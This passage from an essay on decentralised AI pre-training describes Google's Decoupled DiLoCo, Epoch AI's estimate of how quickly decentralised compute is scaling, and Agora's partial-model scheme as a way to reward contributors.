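Google's DiLoCo method, from 2023, introduced the pattern of many local steps between exchanges that INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both built on. The latest version, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), splits one giant cluster into several groups of chips that work independently and report to a central synchroniser when they are ready. Google deliberately made hardware fail during training, and the model came out about as good as one trained in the usual way. Google owns all the chips, so it has no need to score or pay anyone. The benefit of the method here is that training can continue when part of the system breaks.

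Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the computing power behind decentralised training is growing about 20-fold a year. It finds that training at the scale of the leading models is technically feasible this way, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade. If that is right, persuading enough chip owners to join is a bigger obstacle than the internet connection.

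A token is one way to persuade them, and splitting the model may be another. *Agora* (2026) describes an open system for consumer devices in which, as in Orion, each agent only ever holds part of the model. A further technique is meant to stop agents from extracting the rest. By contrast, anyone can get a full copy of Covenant-72B, however little they contributed to training it. If no agent had a full copy, the network could charge outsiders to use the model and share the income among those who trained it. It could also give a less accurate model to agents who contribute less, as accuracy shaping threatens to do. Federated learning undermines that threat by sending every agent the model in every round.
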